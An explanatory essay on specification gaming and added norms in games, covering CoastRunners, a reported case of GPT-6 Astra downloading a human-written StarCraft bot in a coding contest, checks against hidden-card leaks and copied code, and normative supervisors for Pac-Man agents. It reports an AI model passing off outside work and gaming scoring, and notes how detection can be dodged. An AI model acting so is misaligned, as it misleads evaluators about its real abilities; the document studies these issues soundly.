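The best-known early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to maximise those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

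An example with invented numbers shows how circling can score higher than finishing. Suppose a boat that finishes the race collects 1,000 points and the race then ends. In the lagoon, three targets worth 20 points each reappear every five seconds, so circling earns 12 points a second. After about 83 seconds the circling boat has matched the finisher's score and can keep adding to it, so more training would only make the agent better at circling.

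The boat did nothing the game prohibited, and the agent could not have known that it should finish, because the score was its only information about the task. Most people would therefore blame the choice of score, not the agent. A language model's situation is different because its task is given in words, which usually contain some information about what the organisers want.

### The borrowed StarCraft bot

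In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was supposed to write a program to play *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game about building bases and armies, but it downloaded one that a person had already written. The program was for StarSkirmish, a contest that Kai McPheeters runs between programs written by language models. The case got a good deal of press coverage, and the reports differ on some important details.

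McPheeters published the contest's format in *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) on 26 September, a week before the incident. Each model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays as the Protoss, one of the game's factions. It can compile its code, play practice games against several tiers of opponents and read summaries of those games. It also has a command line, a text editor and "research subagents", helper models it can send to look things up. When the hour ends, the harness collects whatever code is there.

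The published format does not ban outside code. It omits the full prompt, which may have included a ban, though none of the press reports mentions one. McPheeters is clearer about the purpose, describing the contest as a measure of how strong a bot each model can *write*.

The scoring formula did not reflect that purpose. McPheeters first gave each bot a rating *R* based on all its games, then calculated *G(R)*, the average share of games that a bot with that rating should win against twelve reference bots. Nine of these were competitive bots written by people, and three were simple demonstration bots. The score was

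100 × (*G(R)* − *G(R*_weakest*)*) / (*G(R*_strongest*)* − *G(R*_weakest*)*).

The strongest reference bot was Stardust, written by a person. An exact copy of it should get the same rating, apart from chance, and so score about 100. To beat that score honestly, a model would have had to write, within an hour, a better bot than any by the human authors on the list.

Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that viewers on 2 October watched Astra compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. While struggling, Astra downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020. McPheeters then posted that he was rolling back Astra's code so that it was "not contaminated", and let the model continue.

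The reports differ on what Astra did with the download. Kotzer writes that Astra "tagged in" Stardust, and Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that Astra ran Stardust as its own bot. Tagliaferri, in *GPT-6 Astra in difficoltà a StarCraft*, describes only an attempt to replace Astra's program. McPheeters's post about the rollback supports the milder claim that outside code got into Astra's work, but it does not show whether a copy of Stardust ever played a match that counted.

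It is also unclear how McPheeters found out. Spider's Web reports that he noticed quickly, but not how. People were following the session live, and one of them, Rod Breslau, posted about the download the same day, so McPheeters may have found out simply because someone was watching.

The session seems to have differed from the standard one-hour test, because Kotzer describes Astra as struggling through the day, and McPheeters reported a few hours after the rollback that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. The format published in September is the best available guide to the rules on 2 October, but it may not match them exactly.

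Astra's own bot apparently did not stay that strong, or was not that strong against every opponent. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked on social media two days later whether Astra could avoid a 1,000–0 loss, then reported that it could not. Slashdot does not name the opponent, so the two results may not be comparable.

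*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, reports a new round in which the models had no internet access. They started with two standard code libraries, the source code of the three demonstration bots and a skeleton bot that only gathered resources. McPheeters does not link these changes to the incident, but they make it much harder to copy a finished bot. Astra came first among nine models but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots, so a model trying only to maximize its score would have a lot to gain from copying one of those bots.

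### Programs that look at hidden cards

A bot can also win unfairly by using information that its player should not have, even if every move it makes is legal and all its code is original. This is a practical problem for researchers who use language models to write game-playing programs and keep the ones that win most.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Google DeepMind. Language models propose changes to C++ code, the system tests the new programs in games, and the successful ones become the starting point for further changes.

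The programs choose moves by simulating how a game might continue. In chess they can simulate from the actual position, but in a card game the opponent's hand is hidden, and they have only the player's information state, which is everything the player has seen so far. A component called the history resampler therefore fills in the hidden parts with a guess that fits the information state. The program simulates play from many such guesses and picks a move that does well across them.

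A resampler that reads the real hand instead of guessing gives the program an enormous advantage. Suppose a player holds a queen in a three-card game, so the opponent has either the jack or the king, with equal probability. There are two chips in the pot, and the opponent bets one more, as this opponent does with either card. Calling the bet wins three chips against the jack and loses one against the king, while folding wins and loses nothing. An honest program should call every time, for an average gain of

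½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 chip.

A program that can see its opponent's card calls against the jack and folds against the king, which gains ½ × 3 = 1.5 chips on average. Calling and folding are both legal, so the rule engine does not flag either move.

A language model could introduce such a leak by accident, through a careless line of code, and the program would then win more games and become the parent of many later programs. To prevent this, Li and colleagues run automated checks on the resamplers to make sure they do not look at the opponent's hidden state. A program has to pass these checks before it plays any test games, so one that fails never earns a score or produces descendants.

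Checking that each guess is consistent with what the player has seen would never catch a resampler that cheats by using the opponent's real hand, because the real hand is always consistent with what the player has seen. The check would catch other errors, such as dealing the opponent a second queen.

A better check compares two deals that look the same to the player. If *h* and *h′* are complete histories with the same information state, a resampler that uses only the player's information must produce each guess with the same probability for both. In the three-card game, a tester could run the resampler once with the jack in the opponent's hand and once with the king, using the same random numbers each time. If the guess changes with the hidden card, the resampler has used information the player does not have.

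Even this check can miss a program that reads the hidden card only occasionally. If a resampler reads the real card in 10% of cases, 20 such comparisons will expose it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At 1% of cases, the probability falls to 18%. A leak that occurs only in unusual positions could go undetected through far more tests if the tester never tries those positions. The check also covers only the component it is applied to, so another part of the program might still read the hidden card.

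### What each detection method misses

Organisers need a different check to detect copied bots. They can compare each entry's code with a collection of known bots and look for long matching passages. They first have to remove the code that every model received, or independently written entries that use the same libraries would look like copies of each other.

Such a comparison would easily catch an unaltered copy of Stardust. It would do much worse if a model renamed the variables and reorganised the functions, which a language model can do quickly, or if the original was missing from the collection. Cutting off internet access does not completely solve the problem either, because a model may have been trained on the code of public bots and could reproduce parts of it from memory, perhaps without any record of where they came from.

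Match results can reveal a copied bot even when its code has been disguised. In the October round, each bot played every opponent 18 times. A copy of Stardust should win about half its games against the original. If an honest bot wins 7% of its games against Stardust and the games are independent, its chance of winning at least nine of 18 is about one in a million. Such a result would justify a closer look but would not prove copying, because a model might have made a real breakthrough. A bot that borrowed only one useful component would probably not stand out.

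Logs of the game state help with another kind of exploit, in which an agent changes the position directly, as in the earlier example of the deleted black rook. An organiser who has the starting position *s₀* and the list of moves can apply the transition function *T* to each move in turn:

*s₁* = *T(s₀, m₁)*, *s₂* = *T(s₁, m₂)*, and so on.

The replayed position would still contain the rook, which would expose the change. The check fails if the agent can also alter the record of moves, so organisers should keep that record on a machine the agent cannot reach. Replaying the moves also cannot reveal an exploit that does not tamper with the game state. A replay of the CoastRunners boat would match the original, as would a replay of the matches Stardust played under Astra's name.

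Transcripts show what an agent did outside the game. A download normally leaves a command in the record, and the agent may have written why it wanted the file. McPheeters already uses each run's record to study how the models spent their hour, and found, for example, that the models that practised most against strong opponents tended to score best.

The main difficulty is the amount of material. Nine models with five one-hour runs each produce 45 hours of activity, and a single relevant command is easy to miss. Organisers can have another model search the transcripts, but it will also make mistakes. Some actions may not appear in a readable form, for instance if the agent runs a script that fetches a file as one of many steps. The atomic chess results also suggested that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted, so an innocent explanation in the transcript does not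 prove that the action was innocent.

Organisers can test whether an agent would still copy code after being told not to by repeating the run with an explicit rule, such as "Do not use code from any other StarCraft bot, except the files supplied." Even a complete transcript of the original run cannot show this. If the copying stops, the model probably misunderstood what was allowed or disregarded a limit until it was stated. Continued copying is much more worrying because the model is then breaking an explicit rule.

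Showing that a model rarely copies requires many runs. If a model copies in none of five runs, its true rate of copying could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that rate would get through five runs without copying about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 runs with no copying. The stated rule covers only the exploit it names, and may also suggest to the model that somebody is checking.

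The new StarSkirmish format cannot test whether a model would respect a ban on downloading Stardust, because models in that format have no internet access.

Outside games, too, cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. Palisade Research in 2025 and Goodhart Labs in 2026 published studies of AI models cheating at chess.

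### Is it cheating if nobody prohibited it?

Kotzer's article accuses Astra of lying, cheating and stealing. A PC Gamer writer quoted on Slashdot had not seen "an example quite so brazen" of an AI taking human work, but considered the incident harmless in isolation. Whether Astra cheated depends on whether an agent can break an unstated rule.

The best defence of Astra starts from the fact that the published format did not prohibit outside code and so, on the simplest view of norms, permitted it. Good programmers often look for an existing solution before writing their own. Astra also had research helpers and evidently a working internet connection, so it could reasonably infer that it was welcome to use what it found. Organisers can easily add a sentence to the prompt prohibiting outside code. If they don't, it seems unfair to hold the agent to a rule they thought of only after seeing what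 it did.

This defence also has a practical basis. If agents must obey every limit an organiser might have had in mind, the organiser can reject any surprising strategy after the fact, including some of the kind that contests are meant to find. A StarCraft bot that wins with a strange attack nobody has tried before has done nothing wrong, even if the attack irritates its opponents' developers.

The opposing case rests on what the task is, so it does not need a hidden prohibition. Each model's task in StarSkirmish is to write a bot, and a downloaded bot is not one the model wrote. Searle makes a similar point when he says that certain rules make chess the game it is. Likewise, Reiland's copyist at the display board is not playing, and Suits's runner would not win the race by cutting across the infield, even if no sign forbade it.

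Defenders of this view can add that no list of prohibitions would be complete. A ban on downloading bots would not settle whether a model may retype one from memory, have another model write one or translate one from a different programming language. This is Badea and Artus's point about interpretation. People who set tasks for one another rely on a shared sense of the purpose, and a language model has been trained on enough text about programming contests to make a good guess at the purpose of this one.

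The second argument is stronger on whether the result should count. A copy of Stardust is no evidence of how well Astra writes StarCraft bots, regardless of the prompt, so McPheeters was right to remove the code. But a result can be invalid even if the agent did nothing wrong, just as a runner who takes a wrong turn because a sign is missing hasn't completed the course but hasn't cheated.

Whether Astra cheated in that more serious sense depends on facts missing from the public accounts, such as whether the prompt mentioned outside code, whether Astra's reasoning showed that it expected the organiser to object, and whether it tried to pass Stardust off as its own work. A model that openly reported using Stardust would have a much better defence than one that deleted the author's name. None of the reports describes a false statement by Astra, so they don't support the accusation that it lied.

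The claim that Astra acted out of frustration is weaker still. Breslau used the word in his post, and Tagliaferri reports that McPheeters did too. Tagliaferri warns against attributing emotions to a language model and suggests a simpler explanation, that Astra judged a stronger program to be the best way to win. Both explanations fit the observed series of losses followed by a download. Repeated runs could help distinguish them, for instance by giving the model the same access to Stardust before it has lost any games.

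McPheeters's response was milder than the headlines. He treated the downloaded code as contamination, restored the earlier version and let Astra continue. That was a sensible way to handle a breach of a rule the published format had not stated.

Copying a whole bot is also easier to judge than copying part of one. StarSkirmish lets models read the demonstration bots, and the October round supplies libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps. A model might go a little further and borrow Stardust's opening strategy, or 50 lines of its unit-control code. The purpose of the contest doesn't clearly settle whether that is acceptable, and reasonable organisers could disagree. An agent cannot be expected to infer a rule that the organisers have not yet decided on.

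## Adding norms to a game

Organisers can add a rule to a game without changing which moves are legal. The chess teacher's ban on an early checkmate was one example. The most detailed experiments with added norms use versions of the arcade game Pac-Man that forbid the agent to eat ghosts, even though eating them is legal and earns points.

Pac-Man moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them. The maze in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) has 97 food pellets, two power pellets, and a blue and an orange ghost that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each scared ghost and 500 for a win. He loses 500 points for a loss and 1 for every step. Each power pellet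 gives him a chance to eat both ghosts, so ghosts account for up to 800 of the 2,170 points available.

A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, while a "vegetarian" one may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. The agent learns to play by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward, and it learns nothing about either norm from this training. A separate program, the normative supervisor, checks the agent's possible actions before it moves.

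### From a position to a permitted move

The fullest account of the supervisor comes from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. Each turn has four steps:

1. The supervisor translates the position into a list of facts.
2. A theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from a set of statements, combines the facts with the norms and works out which actions the norms forbid.
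3. The supervisor removes those actions from the agent's options.
4. The agent picks the remaining action with the highest learned value.

This resembles masking, except that the supervisor removes legal moves and has to let one through if the norms forbid them all.

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3), where the first number gives the column and the second the row, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north. The prover receives statements like these:

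```
Facts:   Pac-Man is at (2,3). The ghost is at (2,5). The ghost is scared.
Rule 1:  Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.
Rule 2:  If Pac-Man is at (2,3) and the ghost is at (2,5),
         the ghost is in range to the north.
Rule 3:  If the ghost is scared and in range to the north,
         and Pac-Man must not eat it, Pac-Man must not go north.
```

Rule 1 is the norm. The other two connect it to actions the agent can take, since "eat" is not one of its five actions (north, south, east, west and stop). In this position, going north counts as eating the ghost, so Rule 3 works like one of Searle's constitutive rules. The ghost is in range because it could step onto (2,4) in the same turn as Pac-Man. The supervisor is deliberately cautious and forbids any action that would leave Pac-Man within one square of a scared ghost's current position.

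The prover derives that Pac-Man must not go north. If the agent's learned values are 300 for north, 180 for south and 150 for stopping, it would normally go north, but with the supervisor it goes south.

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, which allows rules to have exceptions. An obligation holds if some applicable rule supports it and every rule against it is either inapplicable or overridden by a stronger applicable rule. Adding "Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost" as an exception would block Rule 1 for that ghost and so remove the ban on going north towards it. A designer can therefore change the norms without retraining the agent.

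### When every action breaks a norm

Neufeld and colleagues took one position from the supervisor's log of violations. A scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and another was just around the corner to the north-west. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop. For illustration, Pac-Man is at (5,3), the ghost to the east is blue and at (6,3), and the other ghost is orange and at (4,4). Distances count horizontal and vertical steps.

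| Action | Pac-Man's next square | Distance to blue ghost | Distance to orange ghost | Ghost at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (6,3) | 0 | 3 | Blue |
| West | (4,3) | 2 | 1 | Orange |
| Stop | (5,3) | 1 | 2 | Blue |

A vegetarian Pac-Man could go west, but every action is forbidden to a vegan one. The supervisor then looks for the least bad action. It assumes each action in turn and calculates

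score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

A rule is defeated here if the assumed action conflicts with it. In this position, one rule forbids going east, another forbids going west, and a third forbids stopping. Going east defeats the first and leaves the other two in force, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. Going west and stopping also score 1, and the other rules in play don't change the comparison. The supervisor sends all three actions back to the agent, which chooses by its learned values.

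If the orange ghost were at (4,3) instead, right next to Pac-Man, stopping would put both ghosts at risk. Two rules would then forbid stopping, one would forbid moving east, and one would forbid moving west. East and west would each score 3 − 1 = 2, and stopping would score 2 − 2 = 0, so the supervisor would rule out stopping.

This score is easy to compute, but it is a crude measure of how bad an action is. Pac-Man is much more likely to eat a ghost by stepping onto its square than by waiting next to it, yet each action counts as one broken rule. The score also depends on how the designer wrote the norms, since splitting one norm into two rules doubles its weight.

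### How well the filter worked

Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 games under each set of norms. They call the agent "hungry" because it had learned to eat scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
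| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.80 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, no power pellets | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, no entry to areas around power pellets | 0% | −174.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 without noticeably affecting the win rate. In the group's first experiment, the hungry agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm, but that test lasted only 100 games.

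Nearly all the forced violations in the log happened when two scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man between them. A violation can also be forced when a ghost blocks the entrance to a dead end with Pac-Man inside, which happened once in 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues argue that no other position in this maze leaves a vegan Pac-Man without a permitted action, because two ghosts cannot block three exits.

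The log also recorded an accident in which Pac-Man ate the blue ghost without breaking a rule. Both moved onto a power pellet's square at the same moment. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, and the supervisor reasoned correctly from that. The game then made the ghost scared before working out who had eaten whom.

The last two rows of the table cover attempts to rule out violations completely. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, no ghost is ever scared. Pac-Man can still win in theory, because power pellets don't count towards clearing the maze, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The agent had learned its values without the norm, so it kept trying to go through the forbidden squares. When the supervisor blocked that, the agent's second choice was sometimes to stop, and it could stay stuck until a ghost caught it. The stricter version also put some ordinary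 food pellets out of reach, which made winning impossible.

### Norms as a second reward

An agent that learned about the norms during training could plan around them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the supervisor to train the agent instead of restricting it. The agent may take any action, but it receives a penalty whenever the prover shows that the norms forbid what it did:

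*R*_norm(*s*, *a*) = −1 if the norms forbid action *a* in state *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns two values for each policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. *V*_game(*s*) is the expected total of future game rewards from state *s*, and *V*_norm(*s*) is the expected total of future penalties, with later amounts counting for less in both. One version of the method looks for the policy that maximises

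*V*_game(*s*) + *w* × *V*_norm(*s*),

where the weight *w* is a positive number that sets how much the norms matter. Suppose that eating a ghost leads to an expected game score of 700 and one penalty, while avoiding it leads to 520 and no penalty. With *w* = 100, eating is worth 600 and the agent eats the ghost. With *w* = 200, eating is worth only 500 and the agent avoids it.

A second version ranks the two goals. It keeps only the actions with the best expected norm value, then picks the one with the best expected game value, so it needs no weight.

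Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best with the norms, since doubling every penalty doubles *V*_norm for every policy. In the weighted version, the designer must still choose a number, because doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling *w*.

The first tests used a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games, with and without the supervisor filtering its actions. The weighted and ranked versions learned the same policy, so they share a row.

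| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Game reward and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Game reward and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, the agent ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The filter alone prevented this but made the agent play much worse. With both, the agent got the best score and ate only one ghost, in the same kind of power-pellet accident as before. Neufeld compares the filter to a warning that a self-driving car receives only at the entrance to a private road. The car has to turn back, but it would have taken another route if it had learned about the road in advance.

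In the full-size maze, agents ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with penalties alone, 43 with the filter alone and 21 with both. Neufeld concludes that penalties worked better than the filter, but a gap of nine ghosts could easily be chance; the advantage of combining them is better supported. The ranked version is missing from these results because its Pac-Man never left its starting position, where it could not break the norm. Since the norm came strictly first, any risk of violating it outweighed winning the game.

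Penalties also make norms harder to change. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts, the filtered agent ate 0.831 of them per game, but the agent trained with penalties ate only 0.018. The penalty-trained agent's description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn to treat blue ghosts differently from the others. After Neufeld added the colours to the description, this agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game.

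### Ranking norms with answer sets

The supervisor's score treats all broken rules alike. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) replaces defeasible logic with answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for solutions, called answer sets. Each norm becomes a weak constraint, a condition that a solution may violate for a penalty at a set level. The solver minimises penalties at the highest level first, so no number of lower-level breaches can outweigh one at a higher level.

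Their "weak vegan" norms use these levels. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost (level 3), must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten one (level 2), and must stop for one move after eating any ghost (level 2). In the trapped position above, before Pac-Man has eaten anything, going east or stopping would break the level 3 ban. Going west breaks only a level 2 ban, so the solver selects west.

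Hatschka and colleagues trained the agent on 250 games and evaluated the supervisor on 1,000. Their table compares the results with figures for the original supervisor.

| Norms | Reasoner | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
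| Vegetarian | Defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,413.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | Answer sets | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

The answer-set version was about a third faster. It also ate fewer ghosts under the vegan norm (31 versus 43 in 1,000 games), but that difference could be due to chance.

The vegetarian comparison is misleading because the original supervisor's figures, a 94.0% win rate and an average score of 1,413.80, match its early run of 100 games. In its run of 1,000 games, it won 89.3% and averaged 1,343.80, slightly below the answer-set version. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their agent scored lower because it prioritizes not eating forbidden ghosts over winning, but the longer run shows no clear drop in performance to explain.

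Under the weak vegan norm, Pac-Man ate two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under the plain vegan norm. When it had to eat a ghost, it nearly always spared the blue one, which the norms ranked higher.

### An obligation that applies after a breach

Neufeld and colleagues added this norm to the vegan version: "If Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still." This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if Pac-Man breaks the ban on eating ghosts. Such obligations are common outside games. For example, someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise.

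Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation is broken, cause trouble for standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system for obligations. For example, Pac-Man might be forbidden to eat a ghost but obliged, if he eats it anyway, to do so while standing still. Eating a ghost while standing still entails eating a ghost, so in that system an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. If Pac-Man ate the ghost, he would then be obliged both to eat it and not to eat it.

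Treating the new norm as an exception would avoid the contradiction but change the norm's meaning. If Pac-Man were permitted to eat ghosts while standing still, it could wait in a corridor for scared ghosts to walk into it without breaking a norm. Under the contrary-to-duty obligation, eating a ghost while standing still is still a violation, though a lesser one than eating it while moving.

The original supervisor handles this correctly in the trapped position. Moving east or west now breaks two norms, the ban on eating and the duty to stand still, while stopping breaks only the ban on eating. The supervisor therefore recommends stopping, whereas previously the three actions tied.

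The simple penalty cannot make this distinction. All three actions are forbidden, so each one receives the same penalty of −1, and the agent chooses between them based on the game's rewards. The hungry agent may well go east for an immediate 200 points. Raising the penalty to −1,000 or the weight to a million would not help, because the penalty would still be the same for all three actions.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, therefore counts violations. A violation occurs when the prover can show that something is obligatory but not that it is the case. Stopping would then score −1 and moving east or west −2, so an agent could learn to stop. Neufeld tests the method in a game about a travelling merchant, who must stay out of dangerous areas but, if bandits attack there, must hand over the goods instead of fighting. One dangerous area is unavoidable,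 so the merchant has to break the first norm there and then follow the second. The agent does not learn this with the simple penalty, but counting violations corrects the problem.

Counting violations still treats serious and trivial ones alike unless the designer adds weights. Discounting, which makes later penalties count for less, can also produce odd choices. If each step reduces a penalty by 10%, a violation ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of one now, so the agent would accept two violations later to avoid one now.

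In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) describe a related method that also penalizes violations. They report that it can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and time-dependent obligations.

### Constraints on a whole policy

A penalty makes violations expensive, but a high enough game reward can still pay for them. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead make the norm a condition that the whole policy has to meet. They look for the policy π that maximises

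*V*_π(*s*₀), subject to φ being true when the agent follows π from *s*₀,

where *s*₀ is the starting state and φ is the content of the obligation. This content can include a probability. For Pac-Man, it might require a probability of at least 85% that the agent clears the maze without eating a ghost on the way. That is a more realistic demand than never eating a ghost, because the ghosts move at random and can trap even a careful player.

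The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the condition. It then goes through the states one by one, discards actions that would make the probability too low, and switches to the remaining action with the highest value if that improves the policy. It stops when no change in a single state helps. Makarova and Abbas prove that the result is a local optimum, though a better policy may exist.

The tests of the algorithm used two small models, with four and six states. In one test, a robot had to have at least an 85% probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. The basic algorithm settled on a policy that met this condition but was not the best one. Adding random changes helped it move past that policy, but even at the best setting it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. These models are tiny compared with Pac-Man, and the algorithm needs to know the probability of every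 outcome of every action. It also does not yet handle conflicts between norms, so it cannot replace the supervisor when every action breaks a norm.

### Several advisers and norm avoidance

In these experiments, one designer decides which norms apply. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026, University of Luxembourg) instead proposes a system in which several advisers represent different people or organisations, such as a user, a manufacturer and the police.

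The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and some arguments defeat others. For example, an emergency might be a reason to set aside a speed limit, and an icy road might be a reason to restore it. The system uses the outcome to judge the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from these judgements as well as from its ordinary reward. Alcaraz tested this part of the system in versions of Taxi, a simple grid-based driving task.

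The thesis also examines norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms much as other agents exploit a score. For instance, an agent might create circumstances in which a norm doesn't apply. The Pac-Man that waits for ghosts to walk into it would be doing this.

Neufeld and colleagues had already tried norms that encourage such behaviour. In an "all-or-nothing" version, eating one ghost lifted the vegan ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, but only 55 counted as violations because later ghosts in the same game were permitted. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from these extra rewards to get into positions where it had to eat a ghost. That would be norm avoidance, but the evidence is weak. The ordinary vegan agent ate 43 ghosts, so it committed at most 43 violations, and the rise to 55 could be chance.

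### What the added norms cost

The vegan norm lowered the hungry agent's average score by 398 points, or about a quarter. Roughly 340 of those points were rewards for ghosts it no longer ate, a loss it could not avoid while obeying the norm. The win rate hardly changed, so the agent probably lost most of the other 58 points by taking extra steps. This smaller loss might be avoidable, because the agent had not learned the best way to play without eating ghosts.

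In Pac-Man, the theorem prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per check on a laptop, with rarely more than 50 rules to consider. Finding the least bad action took about 46 milliseconds. Larger sets of norms would take longer, and training with penalties requires a check at every step of thousands of games. Neufeld's 2024 paper substantially reduces the computing time by working out the prover's verdicts in advance and storing them.

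Translating game states into facts is likely to be harder in other games. The Pac-Man software gives the supervisor the exact position of every ghost and whether it is scared. An agent that sees only an image of the screen would have to infer these facts, and the prover would draw conclusions from a wrong fact just as it would from a correct one. Many norms also depend on facts that no game records. A supervisor enforcing a ban on deceiving other players in Werewolf, for example, would need to know what a player believed and intended.

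Someone also has to write the norms and connect them to actions. Even for a norm as short as "Do not eat ghosts", the supervisor needs separate rules to establish when each of the five actions counts as eating. Hatschka and colleagues likewise found that simple obligations could require many constraints. In practice, they replaced the ban on eating with bans on moving towards scared ghosts, so the programmers had worked out much of what the norm required before the solver started.

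A theorem prover can guarantee that its conclusions follow from the rules, but not that the rules express what the designer meant. The Pac-Man that could not enter the areas around the power pellets never broke its norms, but it lost every game. Alcaraz's thesis addresses part of this problem with an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind advisers' decisions from data, so that people don't have to write every exception by hand. Other researchers try to infer the norms from players' behavior.

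## Learning and enforcing norms among players

In the Pac-Man experiments, the designers wrote down the norms. A player who joins an existing group often gets no such list, but can still learn the group's norms from what the other players avoid and punish. Researchers have studied whether artificial agents can infer norms this way, and what happens when agents have to enforce norms on one another.

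### Inferring a norm from behaviour

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a norm exists, given some observed behaviour:

P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm).

P(norm) is the prior, the observer's estimate that the norm exists before seeing any behaviour. P(behaviour | norm) is the likelihood, the chance of that behaviour if the norm exists. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side once assuming the norm exists and once assuming it does not, then scales the two results so they add up to 1.

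Take a newcomer to an orchard who thinks there is a 10% chance of a norm against picking apples on other players' land. Players who pass such an apple leave it alone 95% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The newcomer then sees five apples left alone:

- **Norm:** 0.10 × 0.95⁵ = 0.0774
- **No norm:** 0.90 × 0.50⁵ = 0.0281

The probability that the norm exists is now 0.0774 / (0.0774 + 0.0281), or about 73%. Compliance is evidence of a norm only when players would be tempted to act differently without it. If the apples were sour and players left them alone 95% of the time anyway, the two likelihoods would be equal and the newcomer would learn nothing.

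If a sixth player takes an apple, the probability that the norm exists falls to about 22%. Suppose players punish someone for taking an apple 90% of the time when the norm exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the others then punish the sixth player, the probability rises to 83%. The punishment is as strong evidence as four or five compliant acts.

### Norms in a simulated orchard

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents agents that learn norms this way. They play a Markov game, in which several players act at the same time and the next state depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the current state and their actions. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents look like cleaners, some like farmers and some like "egalitarians", and a norm can apply to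 just one role.

A learner considers 68 possible norms, each with a prior probability of 5%. To calculate how likely each action is under a norm, it plans as if it were the other player. It estimates the value *Q* of each action to someone who follows the norm, and assumes that players choose actions with probability proportional to *e*^*Q*. Actions that break the norm have lower values, so the learner expects to see them less often if the norm exists.

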